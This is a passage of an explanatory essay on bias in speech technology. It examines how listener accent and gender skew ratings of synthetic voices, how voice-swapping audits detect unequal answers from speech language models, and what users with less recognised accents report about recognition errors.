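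Later experiments have given mixed results. In *Does seeing an Asian face make speech sound more accented?*, Zheng and Samuel (2017) blended native and Chinese-accented pronunciations of three words. Of 24 students, those who first saw an Asian face rated the words as more accented than those who first saw a white face, as Rubin's result would predict. The pattern reversed when the researchers swapped the faces, because the students who had started with the Asian face gave higher ratings in both halves. The apparent replication might therefore reflect a chance difference between two groups of 12. When Zheng and Samuel used dubbed videos instead of still pictures, the effect largely disappeared. They concluded that faces can influence how people interpret an accent but not what they hear.

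Age also seems to matter. Hanulíková (2021), in *Do faces speak volumes?*, tested 172 German listeners with standard, regional and Korean-accented German. Older adults rated all three accents as stronger when they saw an Asian face. Teenagers did so only for standard German, and adults aged 30 to 45 showed no effect. When listeners repeated sentences they heard through background noise, seeing an Asian face helped the teenagers and older adults with the Korean accent, presumably because it led them to expect one.

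The evidence that a face makes speech harder to understand is weaker than the evidence that it changes ratings. According to *Color-blind conversations* (2023), a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, McLaughlin and Van Engen asked 640 white adults to transcribe Arabic- and Mandarin-accented English, and the speaker's apparent race made almost no difference. *Language Experience Influences Sociolinguistic Development* (2024) found no effect on either transcription or accent ratings. Attempts to bias listeners with positive or negative comments about non-native speakers have had mixed results. *Searching for the “native” speaker* (Brown, Tusmagambet and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered online experiment, failed to replicate an earlier success.

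Rubin's result therefore seems to depend heavily on the listeners and the set-up. The strong claim that prejudice stops people from understanding clear speech has not held up well. This is only mildly reassuring for tests of synthetic voices, because a MOS is a rating, and prejudice may affect ratings even when it doesn't affect comprehension. *Comprehension under threat* (2026) describes a study in which instructors with more negative attitudes to international students' language skills rated non-native speech as harder to understand, although they transcribed it about as accurately as other instructors did. Someone who saw only their ratings would have attributed the difficulty to the speech.

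### Men, women and automatic raters

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MOS-Bias*, analysed about 39,000 ratings of nearly 5,000 clips, mostly from speech-synthesis and voice-conversion competitions. Men's ratings averaged 2.988 and women's 2.886. The difference was 0.167 points for the worst clips (mean opinion score, or MOS, between 1 and 2) and only 0.030 for the best (MOS between 4 and 5). Ren and colleagues call this gender bias, but "disparity" would be safer because we can't tell from the ratings whether the men were too generous or the women too harsh.

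The effect is small but could matter when two voices have similar scores. If 80% of one voice's raters were men and 80% of the other's were women, the first voice would gain about 0.06 points on average, or 0.10 if the audio was very poor.

Many developers now replace listeners with programs that predict a MOS from the audio. Ren and colleagues trained one on the combined ratings, without data on which listeners were male or female. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores) was 0.372 against the men's ratings and 0.430 against the women's, although women had supplied more of the training ratings. The researchers conclude that the program had learned the men's standard.

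That is plausible, but the figures don't quite establish it. A constant difference of 0.10 points would by itself add only 0.01 to the squared error, but the gap is 0.058. The women's ratings also varied more, which tends to make them harder to predict, and the program may have scored everything too high. Reporting whether its predictions were above or below each group's average would help separate these explanations.

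Automatic raters may also penalise accents. Zhong and colleagues ran UTMOS, a popular automatic rater, on their Edinburgh clips. It scored the rebuilt real speech at 3.73 and the XTTS imitation at 3.91. It scored some other versions of XTTS at about 4.1, although the researchers had deliberately made them worse by training them further on a single American speaker. Slight flaws in the rebuilt speech may partly explain its lower score, but a developer choosing by UTMOS score would have picked the voices with the worst Edinburgh accents.

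### Do listeners favour their own accent?

For *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), 25 listeners each rated 784 clips of speakers with ten English accents. Some clips were real recordings, and the rest came from 24 systems that rebuild or clone speech. Listeners judged how natural each clip sounded, and also whether it had the same speaker and the same accent as a reference clip. These are the average ratings from listeners who shared the speaker's accent and from those who did not:

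| Scale | Real recordings, shared accent | Real recordings, other accent | All clips, shared accent | All clips, other accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 4.145 | 4.026 | 3.616 | 3.489 |
| Same speaker | 4.855 | 4.737 | 4.124 | 3.997 |
| Same accent | 4.831 | 4.650 | 4.236 | 3.955 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one for the naturalness of real recordings (p = 0.16). Huang and colleagues infer that a listener's accent has fairly little effect on how natural they judge real speech to be. They suggest that the difference appears across all clips because most of the systems were trained mainly on American speech, which suits American listeners.

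A simpler explanation is that there were too few real recordings. Clips in the listener's own accent scored higher on naturalness by nearly the same amount among real recordings (0.119 points) as among all clips (0.127 points). But only 160 of the roughly 4,000 clips were real recordings, so the difference was much harder to detect among them.

It is also unclear how far these differences reflect favouritism. Nineteen of the 25 listeners were American, so "shared accent" mostly means Americans rating Americans, and the results would look much the same if the American clips were simply better. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need enough listeners with each of several accents to rate the same clips, but six of the ten accents in this study had no listener who shared them.

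### Real people who sound "unnatural"

A much larger effect appears in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (Onda, Fukayama and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took recordings of 20 Japanese learners of English and four Americans and cleaned up the background noise. They made three more versions of each recording with programs that take speech apart and rebuild it, which gave them synthetic speech with a realistic accent. They collected ratings from 160 native speakers of English and 160 of Japanese, and gave each listener one of four instructions.

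These are the average ratings for the recordings that had been cleaned but not rebuilt:

| Rate how ... it sounds | English listeners: American | English listeners: Japanese-accented | Gap | Japanese listeners: American | Japanese listeners: Japanese-accented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | 4.28 | 2.75 | 1.53 | 4.23 | 3.33 | 0.90 |
| human-like | 3.95 | 2.89 | 1.06 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 0.35 |
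| natural as native speech | 3.96 | 2.51 | 1.45 | 4.18 | 2.78 | 1.40 |
| natural as non-native speech | 3.96 | 2.91 | 1.05 | 3.54 | 3.10 | 0.44 |

American speech scored higher under every instruction and with both groups, including when listeners were told to judge the clips as non-native speech. The same was true of all three rebuilt versions. Among the Japanese speakers, those with weaker accents generally got higher ratings.

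The "human-like" row is unusual because its ratings can be checked against a known fact, which is that every voice in the table belonged to a real person. Yet English listeners gave the Japanese speakers only 2.89, while Japanese listeners gave the same clips 3.65. Some of the learners may have read haltingly, and the noise-cleaning software could have affected their recordings more, but neither would explain the difference between the two groups of listeners. Onda and colleagues suggest that people who don't know an accent are more likely to mistake its features for faults in the synthesis.

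### Why more listeners don't remove a shared bias

A simple model of a rating has four parts. Write $q$ for the quality the test is supposed to measure, $b$ for a bias that all the listeners share, $s_i$ for the personal strictness or generosity of listener $i$, and $e_{ij}$ for the random variation in that listener's rating of clip $j$:

$$r_{ij} = q + b + s_i + e_{ij}$$

If $L$ listeners give $k$ ratings each, their average has an expected value of $q + b$, and its variance is

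$$\frac{\sigma^2}{L}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

As $L$ grows, the variance shrinks towards zero because strict and generous listeners cancel out. The shared bias $b$ stays the same size because nobody in the panel leans the other way. If Onda and colleagues had recruited ten times as many English listeners from the same population, the gap would have stayed close to 1.06, and their estimate of it would have been more precise.

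No one can separate $q$ from $b$ using the ratings alone, because the average depends only on their sum. Separating them requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that both groups of speakers were human.

A mixed panel may have a smaller overall bias, but its result depends on how many listeners come from each group. The gap in human-likeness would be about 0.7 with equal numbers of English and Japanese listeners, and about 0.9 with three English listeners for every Japanese one.

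### What test designers can do

The wording of the instructions is the easiest thing to change. Asking listeners how "human-like" the clips sounded, instead of how "natural", cut the accent gap from 1.53 to 1.06 among English listeners and from 0.90 to 0.35 among Japanese listeners. It also made differences between the rebuilding programs easier to detect. Asking listeners to judge the clips as non-native speech reduced the gap by a similar amount but made the programs harder to tell apart, especially for Japanese listeners. Onda and colleagues therefore prefer "human-like". That seems right for finding technical faults, but it would be the wrong question for an Australian who wants to know whether a voice sounds Australian.

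Choosing raters who know the accent also helps. Zhong and colleagues' screening question checks this better than a rater's birthplace does, since some of the people they rejected lived in Scotland but placed an Edinburgh speaker in southern England. Practice could partly substitute for prior knowledge. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments* (2023), the effort of listening to non-native speech fell to the level for native speech after ten trials, and exposure raised listeners' ratings of the speaker's competence. Practice clips would therefore probably make a panel fairer to unfamiliar accents. But if customers will hear the voice without practice, the panel may rate it more favourably than they would.

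Real recordings of the same accent make a useful baseline for judging synthetic speech. In Onda and colleagues' test, WORLD, the oldest-style program for rebuilding speech, lowered English listeners' human-likeness ratings by 0.66 points for American speech and 0.57 for Japanese-accented speech. Japanese listeners' ratings fell by 0.61 and 0.59. The program therefore did about equal damage to both accents, even though the raw scores were far apart. When the question used the word "natural", English listeners took off 0.59 points for American speech but only 0.31 for accented speech, perhaps because they had already marked down the accent in the real recordings. Subtracting a baseline works only if listeners penalise the accent equally in real and synthetic speech, and the wording of the question affects whether they do.

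Statistical models can adjust for each listener's general strictness, as Michel and colleagues' model did, but they cannot remove a bias that the whole panel shares. Ren and colleagues trained an automatic rater to predict the scores given by men and women separately. Its squared error fell from 0.372 to 0.332 for men and from 0.430 to 0.366 for women. Such a model can predict how each group would probably rate a recording if each rater's group was recorded, but developers still have to decide whose ratings should count.

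The remaining option is to report each listener group separately. This is expensive because every group needs a full-sized panel. The earlier calculation gave 132 listeners per panel, and the number rises to about 190 with a standard deviation of 1.2, which is close to what Ren and colleagues found. But separate results let buyers use scores from listeners like their own audience, instead of the mixed panel's gap of 0.7, which describes neither group. A school in Osaka choosing a voice for its English lessons could use the Japanese listeners' scores, and a company whose callers are mostly American could use the English listeners' scores.

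## Can bias be found by changing only the voice?

Researchers now run a version of Lambert's matched-guise experiments with a speech language model in place of the human listeners. They give the model the same words in two voices and check whether its response changes. They don't need to know the right response, because they compare the two responses with each other.

Lin and colleagues state the condition formally in their survey of fairness in speech technology. Let $X$ be a request from a speaker in group $g$, and let $T_{g \to g'}(X)$ be the same request in a voice from group $g'$. $M$ is the system, and $\psi$ measures the distance between two responses. The system passes if, for every pair of groups,

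$$\psi\big(M(X),\; M(T_{g \to g'}(X))\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. This condition compares the responses to a single request, whereas demographic parity and equalised odds compare how often whole groups get a decision.

The auditor still has to choose the tolerance and the distance. Suppose a model answers a tenant's question in 112 words for one voice and 90 for another. It fails if the tolerance is 20 words but passes if it is 25, and it might pass easily if the distance measures topic instead of length. The auditor must also decide whether the altered voice is faithful, and whether a changed answer is worse or just different.

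### Forty questions in twelve voices

In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) wrote five questions for each of eight situations, such as asking for a raise, enquiring about a flat and reporting a safety problem. They chose six accents of English: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream US and southern British. For each accent, they picked one male-sounding and one female-sounding speaker at random from a collection of recordings. They used a voice-cloning program to generate all 40 questions in each of the 12 voices, making 480 clips. They played every clip to three speech language models, LFMAudio2-1.5B, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni.

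Each response was measured for length and "alignment", meaning how close its embedding was to the question's. The largest differences came from LFMAudio2. Its average alignment was 0.77 for the Eastern European woman and 0.65 for the Eastern European man, but its responses to her were 18 words shorter. Its responses to the American woman were 11 words longer than those to the American man. OmniVinci's responses were 1–4% better aligned for the male voice in five of the six accents. Qwen3-Omni was the most consistent of the three.

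LFMAudio2 served the Eastern European woman better than the man by one measure and worse by the other. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues describe both measures as coarse. A response that just repeated the question would align with it perfectly, and a long response can be padding.

They also counted a response as low quality if its alignment fell in the bottom quarter for that model. Between 15% and 33% of each voice's responses were low quality by this measure, and the differences weren't statistically significant. This definition fixes every model's average rate at about 25%, so the rates can't show how many responses were actually poor. Each voice had 40 responses, so the range was six to thirteen responses. If the responses were independent, chance alone would typically spread 12 voices from about 14% to 36%. Because every voice asked the same questions, the true chance spread is probably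 narrower, and a test that compared the voices question by question might have detected differences.

### What readers thought of the answers

A companion study, *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026), used human judges instead of automatic measures. It kept the same eight situations, accents and models, and added versions of the questions with hesitations. Eighteen people each saw sets of four answers that a model had given to four different accents, and picked the most and least helpful in each set without knowing anything about the voices.

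The researchers fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the 420 resulting rankings. It gives each accent $a$ a worth $\pi_a$, so that the chance of a reader preferring an answer given to accent $a$ over one given to accent $b$ is

$$\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a + \pi_b}$$

| Accent | Worth | Chance of beating the answer given to the US accent |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 0.249 | 55% |
| Mainstream US | 0.202 | – |
| Latin American | 0.157 | 44% |
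| Southern British | 0.152 | 43% |
| Chinese | 0.126 | 38% |
| Eastern European | 0.114 | 36% |

Results for the Eastern European (p < 0.001) and Chinese (p = 0.004) accents were significantly lower than for the American accent. When a Gemini language model ranked all six answers at once in a similar task, the worths ranged only from 0.151 to 0.184, and no accent differed significantly from the American one. An auditor who relied on that ranking alone would probably have concluded that the accents got equally good answers.

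These results are good evidence that people could tell some of the answers apart by quality. They are weaker evidence about accents, because each combination of accent and gender had only one voice. The Eastern European accent, for example, had one male voice and one female voice. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate accent from the individual speaker or from flaws in the synthesis. The order of the accents also doesn't fit a simple prejudice against foreign speech, since the Indian accent came first and the southern British one fourth.

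The answers differed more in substance than in tone. Gemini judged 88% of the pairs it compared to be tied on respectfulness. The answers it scored as unhelpful had a median length of 269 characters, against 517 for the helpful ones, and most of the unhelpful answers gave only generic advice. Gemini scored 42% of the answers to the Eastern European woman as unhelpful, the highest share for any voice, although LFMAudio2 appeared to favour her when alignment was used as the distance.

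Results also depend on the task given to the model. Many tests of bias in speech language models use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) trained models to pick the option that goes against a gender stereotype. One of them, Qwen2-Audio, did so at least 99% of the time on new questions from the same test. But the training had inconsistent effects when the models were asked for career advice, hiring decisions or stories, and they still sometimes suggested nursing to female voices and leadership jobs to male ones.

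A language model scored those longer answers, and three people checked 60 of them. The checkers agreed with the model's scores 86% of the time and with each other 75% of the time. They used a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so they seem to have seen the model's scores before judging, which would tend to raise their agreement with it.

### Does the accent survive the conversion?

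Voice conversion changes the accent or perceived gender of a recording while keeping its words. Voice cloning can produce the same words in different voices from text. With both methods, the quality of the generated voice limits how reliable the comparison is.

In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three services to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Sixty-seven listeners judged that the clones of accented speakers resembled the originals less than the clones of standard speakers did. They also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was larger for accented speech. The most likely explanation is that cloning weakened the accents. But the standard and accented recordings came from different collections, so other differences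 between them may have contributed.

Automatic measures of voice similarity did not detect this. They showed no reliable difference between the two groups once Yang and colleagues accounted for how much each speaker's own recordings varied.

*The Voice Behind the Words* may have a similar problem. The recogniser Whisper got between 10.8% and 11.5% of words wrong for each of the six cloned accents. This is partly reassuring, since it suggests that the clones were about equally clear. But Metzger and colleagues found large gaps between accents in real recordings, so the clones may be easier for machines to understand than real people with those accents. If so, the comparison would understate the bias.

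Real recordings avoid this difficulty but bring back differences between speakers that are unrelated to the trait under study. To deal with this, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used many speakers in *VIBE*, testing 12 models on recordings of 91 actors saying the same 12 sentences and 406 second-language speakers reading the same paragraph. To check whether a difference between groups could be chance, they randomly reassigned speakers to groups 10,000 times and counted how often the reshuffled difference was as large as the real one. They kept each speaker's clips together when reshuffling so that one unusual voice couldn't look like a group effect.

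Every model treated some groups differently. The largest gap, a score of 46 out of 100, came from a model called DeSTA when it suggested hobbies to men and women. In Lin, Hirota and colleagues' formula, the score for two groups is the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change to match the other's. A score of 46 therefore leaves an overlap of 54%, although they write that such a score means one group's distribution "barely overlaps" with the other's.

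Conversion can also keep the speaker the same and change only how they use their voice. Lameris, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Phonation*, made breathy and creaky versions of 148 synthetic voices. In a hiring task scored by a language model, LFMAudio2 offered lower salaries to both versions than to the ordinary voice. This design can't test accent, but it ensures that the result isn't due to other differences between speakers' voices.

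Lameris and colleagues left an OpenAI model out of their main results because it called every speaker male, which they took as a sign that it couldn't detect finer details of a voice. That inference is questionable, because a model may react to an accent that it can't name. The three models in *The Voice Behind the Words* named the speaker's accent correctly in only 19% of clips, compared with 17% expected from guessing, yet readers found their answers to some voices less helpful.

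### How much difference is too much?

Many language models are set up to vary their answers, so a model can respond differently to the same clip. An auditor could start by playing one clip to the model several times, since a difference between voices is little evidence of bias if it is no larger than the difference between repeats.

The effect of changing the voice can also be compared with the effect of a change that should make no difference to anyone. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) read multiple-choice questions to nine models in different synthetic voices, and also reversed the order of the options. On the English questions in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 80% and 82% across three accents and two genders. Reversing the options lowered its score by 0.75 to 4.5 points, so for this model the voice mattered no more than the order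 of the options.

A small voice effect can still be harmful. Everyone is equally likely to get an unlucky order of options, but an effect of accent would fall on the same people every time they used the product. Knowing how much a model's answers vary with details like option order helps an auditor decide whether a voice effect is real, but not whether it is acceptable.

### Worse, or merely different?

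The women in *VIBE* got more suggestions of cooking and yoga, and the men more of hiking and martial arts. This fits familiar stereotypes, but it isn't obvious that either group got worse advice. Any harm is mainly representational.

In a yes-or-no decision, it is usually clear which answer the speaker wants. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic voices to ask for jobs, assignments and awards. For the same request, the chance of a yes differed between male and female voices by an average of 17 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 11 for Gemini 2.5. These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so a model that favoured men in half of the cases and women in the other half could get the same score as one that always favoured men.

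Some answers arguably ought to depend on the speaker. In *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models*, Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,151 questions into three kinds: 402 should get the same answer whoever asks, 449 offer a choice between stereotypes, and 300 have answers that differ by sex, such as "What are my sex chromosomes?" They put the questions to six LLaMA-Omni models in four male and four female voices. Even on the questions whose answers differ by sex, the answers to male and female voices overlapped by 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 means identical.

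The models nearly meet the invariance condition on these questions, but Choi, Seol and colleagues count this as a failure to use relevant information. Neither verdict seems quite right, because a voice is an unreliable guide to someone's chromosomes, especially for transgender people. The best response would be to explain how the answer varies, or to ask. *ParaS2S* (2025), a benchmark for spoken conversation, goes further in rewarding adaptation and can give its top mark to a model that suggests different swimwear to men and women or uses slang with young people. The same pair of answers could therefore fail the invariance condition and get full marks on *ParaS2S*.

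Identical answers can also be biased. On the questions about stereotypes, five of the six LLaMA-Omni models significantly preferred the option associated with men, and they mostly gave the same answers to both sets of voices. A comparison of voices can't detect a stereotype that a model applies to everybody. *VIBE* has a similar limitation. Its lowest scores came from a task in which the models assessed job candidates, and most of them rated nearly everyone as moderately competent and worth average pay. For this reason, Lin, Hirota and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee fairness.

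### Hearing yourself in another voice

Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues also used voice conversion to study how people experience these conversations. In the interactive study, 24 people read questions aloud and heard the conversation in their own voice and in two converted voices, one male and one female. In the observational study, 19 others listened to recorded conversations. Both groups rated a mix of replies from 1 to 5. Two researchers had classed these replies as benign or potentially concerning.

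People who heard themselves in a converted voice rated benign replies as more acceptable than people who observed someone else did (3.73 against 3.27, p = 0.018). They also trusted the system more (3.51 against 3.06, p = 0.033). Since the observers only listened, some of the difference could come from taking part and not from the new voice. The two groups did not differ significantly overall on the concerning replies.

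The scenario about renting a home stood out. People with a converted voice gave the concerning replies an average acceptability of 1.17, compared with 3.44 among observers (p = 0.007) and 2.60 among people using their own voice (p = 0.018). But the analysis was exploratory, and an average of 1.17 could come from as few as six ratings, five of 1 and one of 2. If the researchers looked at all eight situations on all three of their scales (harm, acceptability and trust), they made at least 24 comparisons. A standard correction for that many would require a p-value of about 0.002, which neither result meets. The results justify a larger study of housing questions, but they are too weak to show that people recognise housing discrimination once they hear it happen to "themselves".

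### Explaining a random reply

The participants' comments are more informative than the ratings. One participant wrote that "the AI was more gentle because I had a more feminine voice". Another thought that it "responds better to male voices and takes the issue more seriously". Others mentioned accent, race or speaking speed.

None of these explanations can be right about the conversations the participants heard, because the participant's voice, converted or not, had no effect on the reply. The replies were real output from speech language models, but the researchers had selected them beforehand and assigned them to voices at random. Some replies may originally have been reactions to an accent, such as a request to repeat the question in English. A participant who suspected this could be right about the reply's origin but wrong about why it appeared in that conversation.

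The participants may also have noticed a real pattern. The number of ratings is consistent with each person rating four replies in each of three voices. If half of those 12 replies were concerning and were assigned to voices at random, the male and female voices would get unequal numbers of concerning replies about 73% of the time. Many participants would then have correctly noticed that one gender got worse replies and been mistaken only about the cause.

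Someone using a voice assistant at home has even less evidence of bias, because they can't hear how it would have answered the same words in another voice. They can judge whether its reply was rude or useless, and several participants reasonably objected to being asked to repeat the question in English. But their belief that their accent or gender caused the reply is weak evidence that it did.

People can also miss unequal treatment. The less helpful answers in *The Voice Behind the Words* were mostly polite, short and generic. A woman who got one would have little reason to complain, because she would never see the fuller answer the same model gave someone else.

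## What do affected users report that error rates miss?

People can report how a failure affected them much more reliably than what caused it. Participants in the experiment by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues thought that their voices explained replies which the researchers had assigned at random. But a woman whose voice assistant mishears her knows whether she repeated herself, changed her pronunciation or gave up, and how she felt about it. The word error rate (WER) does not measure any of this. If the recogniser gets her request right at the third attempt, the WER for that attempt is zero, however much she changed her voice.

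### From answers to themes

Researchers collect users' accounts through diaries, interviews and open survey questions. In a diary study, people record each experience soon after it happens, so they rely less on memory. In an interview, the researcher can ask follow-up questions and find out how one event led to another. Open survey questions reach more people, but the answers are often short and researchers can't ask respondents what they meant.

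To turn the answers into findings, researchers code them. A coder reads each answer and attaches labels such as "frustration" or "blames own speech", and the researchers group the labels that keep recurring into themes. A second reader might label the same answers differently, so many studies use two coders and measure how well they agree. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading for a rare label, because two people who hardly ever use it will agree most of the time anyway. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

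$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how often the coders disagreed and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 answers expresses self-blame. Both say yes to 15 answers and no to 75, and they disagree about the other 10. They agree on 90% of the answers, which sounds excellent. But 40 of their 200 decisions are yes and 160 are no, so two decisions drawn at random from the whole pile would differ about 32% of the time:

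$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 40 \times 160}{200 \times 199} \approx 0.32, \qquad \alpha \approx 1 - \frac{0.10}{0.32} \approx 0.69$$

A common minimum for alpha is 0.80, which these coders would reach if they disagreed about six answers instead of ten. A high alpha only means that the coders used the labels in the same way. They could agree perfectly and still be wrong if they both misunderstood a dialect or worked from a badly designed list of labels.

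Small studies are good at finding out that a harm exists. If a share $p$ of a group has suffered it, and $n$ people chosen at random would all mention it if they had, the chance of hearing about it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A random sample of 30 people has a 96% chance of including at least one person affected by a harm that affects one in ten, but only a 26% chance if the harm affects one in a hundred. A sample this small gives a poor estimate of how common the harm is, because it will usually include between one and six affected people when the true rate is one in ten. In practice, the participants are rarely a random sample, and people don't mention everything that has happened to them.

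Interviews can also show how a harm arises. In *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) asked 16 people, most of whom spoke more than one language, to describe a frustrating experience with a voice assistant, and identified six kinds of harm that follow from poor service. One participant, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Seek to Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants*, said that not being understood while not knowing where they were going was "very dangerous and confusing". In the WER, this might count as one wrong street name. But Wenzel and Kaufman only accepted people who had already had bad experiences, so their interviews can't show how many users have them.

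Experiments can test possible harms that interviews identify. Kadoma and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants worried that an audience would think them less competent if they used a speech recogniser. Their own experiment found that faulty subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of a speaker.

### Thirty diaries

*I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of how recognition errors affect people. Thirty African American users of voice technology took part for two weeks through a phone app. For five days they recorded what they were trying to do when they used the technology and how satisfied they were with the result. They also described and re-enacted a bad experience.

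Errors frustrated 23 of the 30 participants, made 15 angry and made ten anxious. Siri had phoned the wrong person for one participant, which led to an awkward moment. Another had sent a message that meant the opposite of what they intended. Twenty-eight of the 30 said they changed how they spoke to get better results, and 20 said having to do this bothered them. One woman said that "it doesn't feel inclusive when I have to change how I speak".

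The figure of 28 out of 30 probably overstates the rate among African American users in general. Mengesha and colleagues used a screening survey to select only people who believed that errors happened because of the way they spoke. People who believe this have an obvious reason to try speaking differently.

The wording of the questions also seems to have mattered. Six of the 30 participants said their race came to mind when an error occurred. But when the researchers asked participants whether they had to change how they talked because the technology didn't understand people from their racial group, 15 of 28 agreed and eight strongly disagreed. The answers don't contradict each other, since the questions differ, but the second question included an explanation that participants only had to accept.

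One researcher coded all the open answers and created a label for any pattern that appeared at least twice, so the counts from those answers, including what participants blamed for errors, depend on one person's reading. By those counts, most participants blamed the technology, often for not coping with accents or slang, and only five blamed how they had spoken. However, Mengesha and colleagues write in their discussion that African Americans attribute errors "to their race rather than the system". The figures on emotions and on changing one's speech come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't depend on the researcher's coding.

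### Five wrong answers or one

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that voice technology could work badly for people of any race. Their study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether errors upset African Americans more than other people. Wenzel and colleagues (2023) tested this with an experiment in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*

The researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white participants through Craigslist in five American cities, all of whom used voice technology at least several times a week. They told participants they were evaluating a new voice assistant and had them make 14 requests over Zoom, such as asking for the weather or setting a timer. There was no assistant, and a researcher played prepared answers in a synthetic voice. Half, chosen at random, got five wrong answers (35.7%) and the rest got one (7.1%). The researchers had set the number of errors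 in advance, so the way participants spoke could not affect how many they got.

Afterwards, everyone filled in standard psychological questionnaires. The one on self-consciousness had nine statements, such as "Right now I am concerned about what other people think of me". Black participants who got five wrong answers were significantly more self-conscious than those who got one, and they had lower self-esteem and a less positive mood. White participants showed little difference on most measures. Their self-esteem also seemed to suffer from the errors, but significantly less than Black participants' self-esteem did.

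The ratings of the assistant give an idea of how large the effects could be:

| Participants | One wrong answer | Five wrong answers | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.30 | 4.46 | −0.84 | −0.96 |
| White | 4.77 | 5.06 | +0.29 | +0.35 |

(Wenzel and colleagues label the white participants' figures as self-consciousness in one sentence, but then interpret them as ratings of the assistant.) The drop among Black participants is large by psychology's usual standards, but the rise among white participants could easily be chance (p = 0.20).

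These estimates are imprecise because each condition had only about 27 people. The 95% interval for the drop among Black participants runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.3 points. An experiment this small would also miss a real effect of a third of a standard deviation about three-quarters of the time, so white participants may have minded the errors more than they appeared to.

Wenzel and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the errors to microaggressions, small slights that can remind people of a stereotype about their group. Many Black Americans have been asked to repeat themselves because of how they talk, so a machine that does the same may remind them of those experiences in a way it wouldn't for a white user. This explanation seems plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The assistant in the experiment sounded like a white woman, and Wenzel and colleagues suggest varying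 the voice to see whether an assistant that sounded Black would have the same effect.

An audit of this imaginary assistant would have found no disparity, because both groups got the same errors, even though those errors hurt one group more. If harms simply add up, a group that gets twice as many errors, each one and a half times as harmful, suffers three times as much harm, but the error rates would show only a twofold difference.

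The experiment doesn't establish how much harm an error does in ordinary life. The researchers measured how participants felt right after a single session and did not check whether they found the assistant realistic. They also based the 35.7% on the WER of 35% that Koenecke and colleagues found for Black speakers, but a WER counts wrong words, and an assistant can get a word wrong and still set the right timer.

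### Four communities

In the largest of these studies, *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed speakers of less widely recognised varieties of American English between July 2023 and August 2025. They recruited 494 people and analysed responses from the 215 who had the right background and answered nearly all the questions. Most participants in Atlanta were Black, and most in Tucson were Native American. Those on the Gulf Coast were Black or French Creole, and those in Miami Beach were mainly Caribbean Hispanic or Black.

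Participants answered the same questionnaire either aloud to an interviewer or online. They could tick several problems and several ways of coping. These are the percentages who gave each answer:

| Answer | Atlanta (86) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) | All (215) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology doesn't consider my background | 44.2 | 52.5 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.5 |
| Takes what I say out of context | 37.2 | 47.5 | 69.8 | 76.0 | 51.2 |
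| Being understood takes too much effort | 27.9 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| Feel self-conscious about my speech | 17.4 | 36.1 | 25.6 | 44.0 | 27.4 |
| Repeat what I said | 87.2 | 75.4 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| Stop using it | 47.7 | 36.1 | 55.8 | 80.0 | 49.8 |
| Would give voice samples | 61.9 | 85.2 | 88.1 | 76.0 | 75.5 |

Liang and Wassink describe the first row as cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion. The option people ticked was milder: voice technologies "don't seem to take into consideration" their background. Someone might tick it because an assistant can't pronounce a cousin's name, without feeling excluded in any deeper way.

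Liang and Wassink describe the 49.8% figure as complete discontinuation, but the survey option was "I just stop using it", in answer to a question about how people deal with a problem. It could easily mean giving up on the assistant for the moment and typing instead. This reading fits better with all 215 people saying they used voice technology regularly. The survey had a separate open question about devices people had given up for good.

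The open answers help explain some of these percentages. One person on the Gulf Coast said Siri calls the wrong contact because it doesn't recognize names with Black cultural roots, and that dictation doesn't recognize the slang word "chile". A Miami Beach participant of Guyanese heritage wanted a "Caribbean Alexa" that would know Caribbean Creole and culture. An audit that has everyone read the same text could miss all these problems.

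Two researchers per dialect applied 14 labels to the answers about memorable experiences, failures and feelings. They discussed doubtful cases at weekly meetings and recoded the answers until their alpha reached at least 0.80. This is more careful than relying on a single coder, but the alpha measures their agreement after discussion, and two new coders using the same labels might agree less. It also measures agreement only within each dialect's pair, so the Tucson pair could have recognised self-blame more readily than the Gulf Coast pair did.

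### The work of being understood

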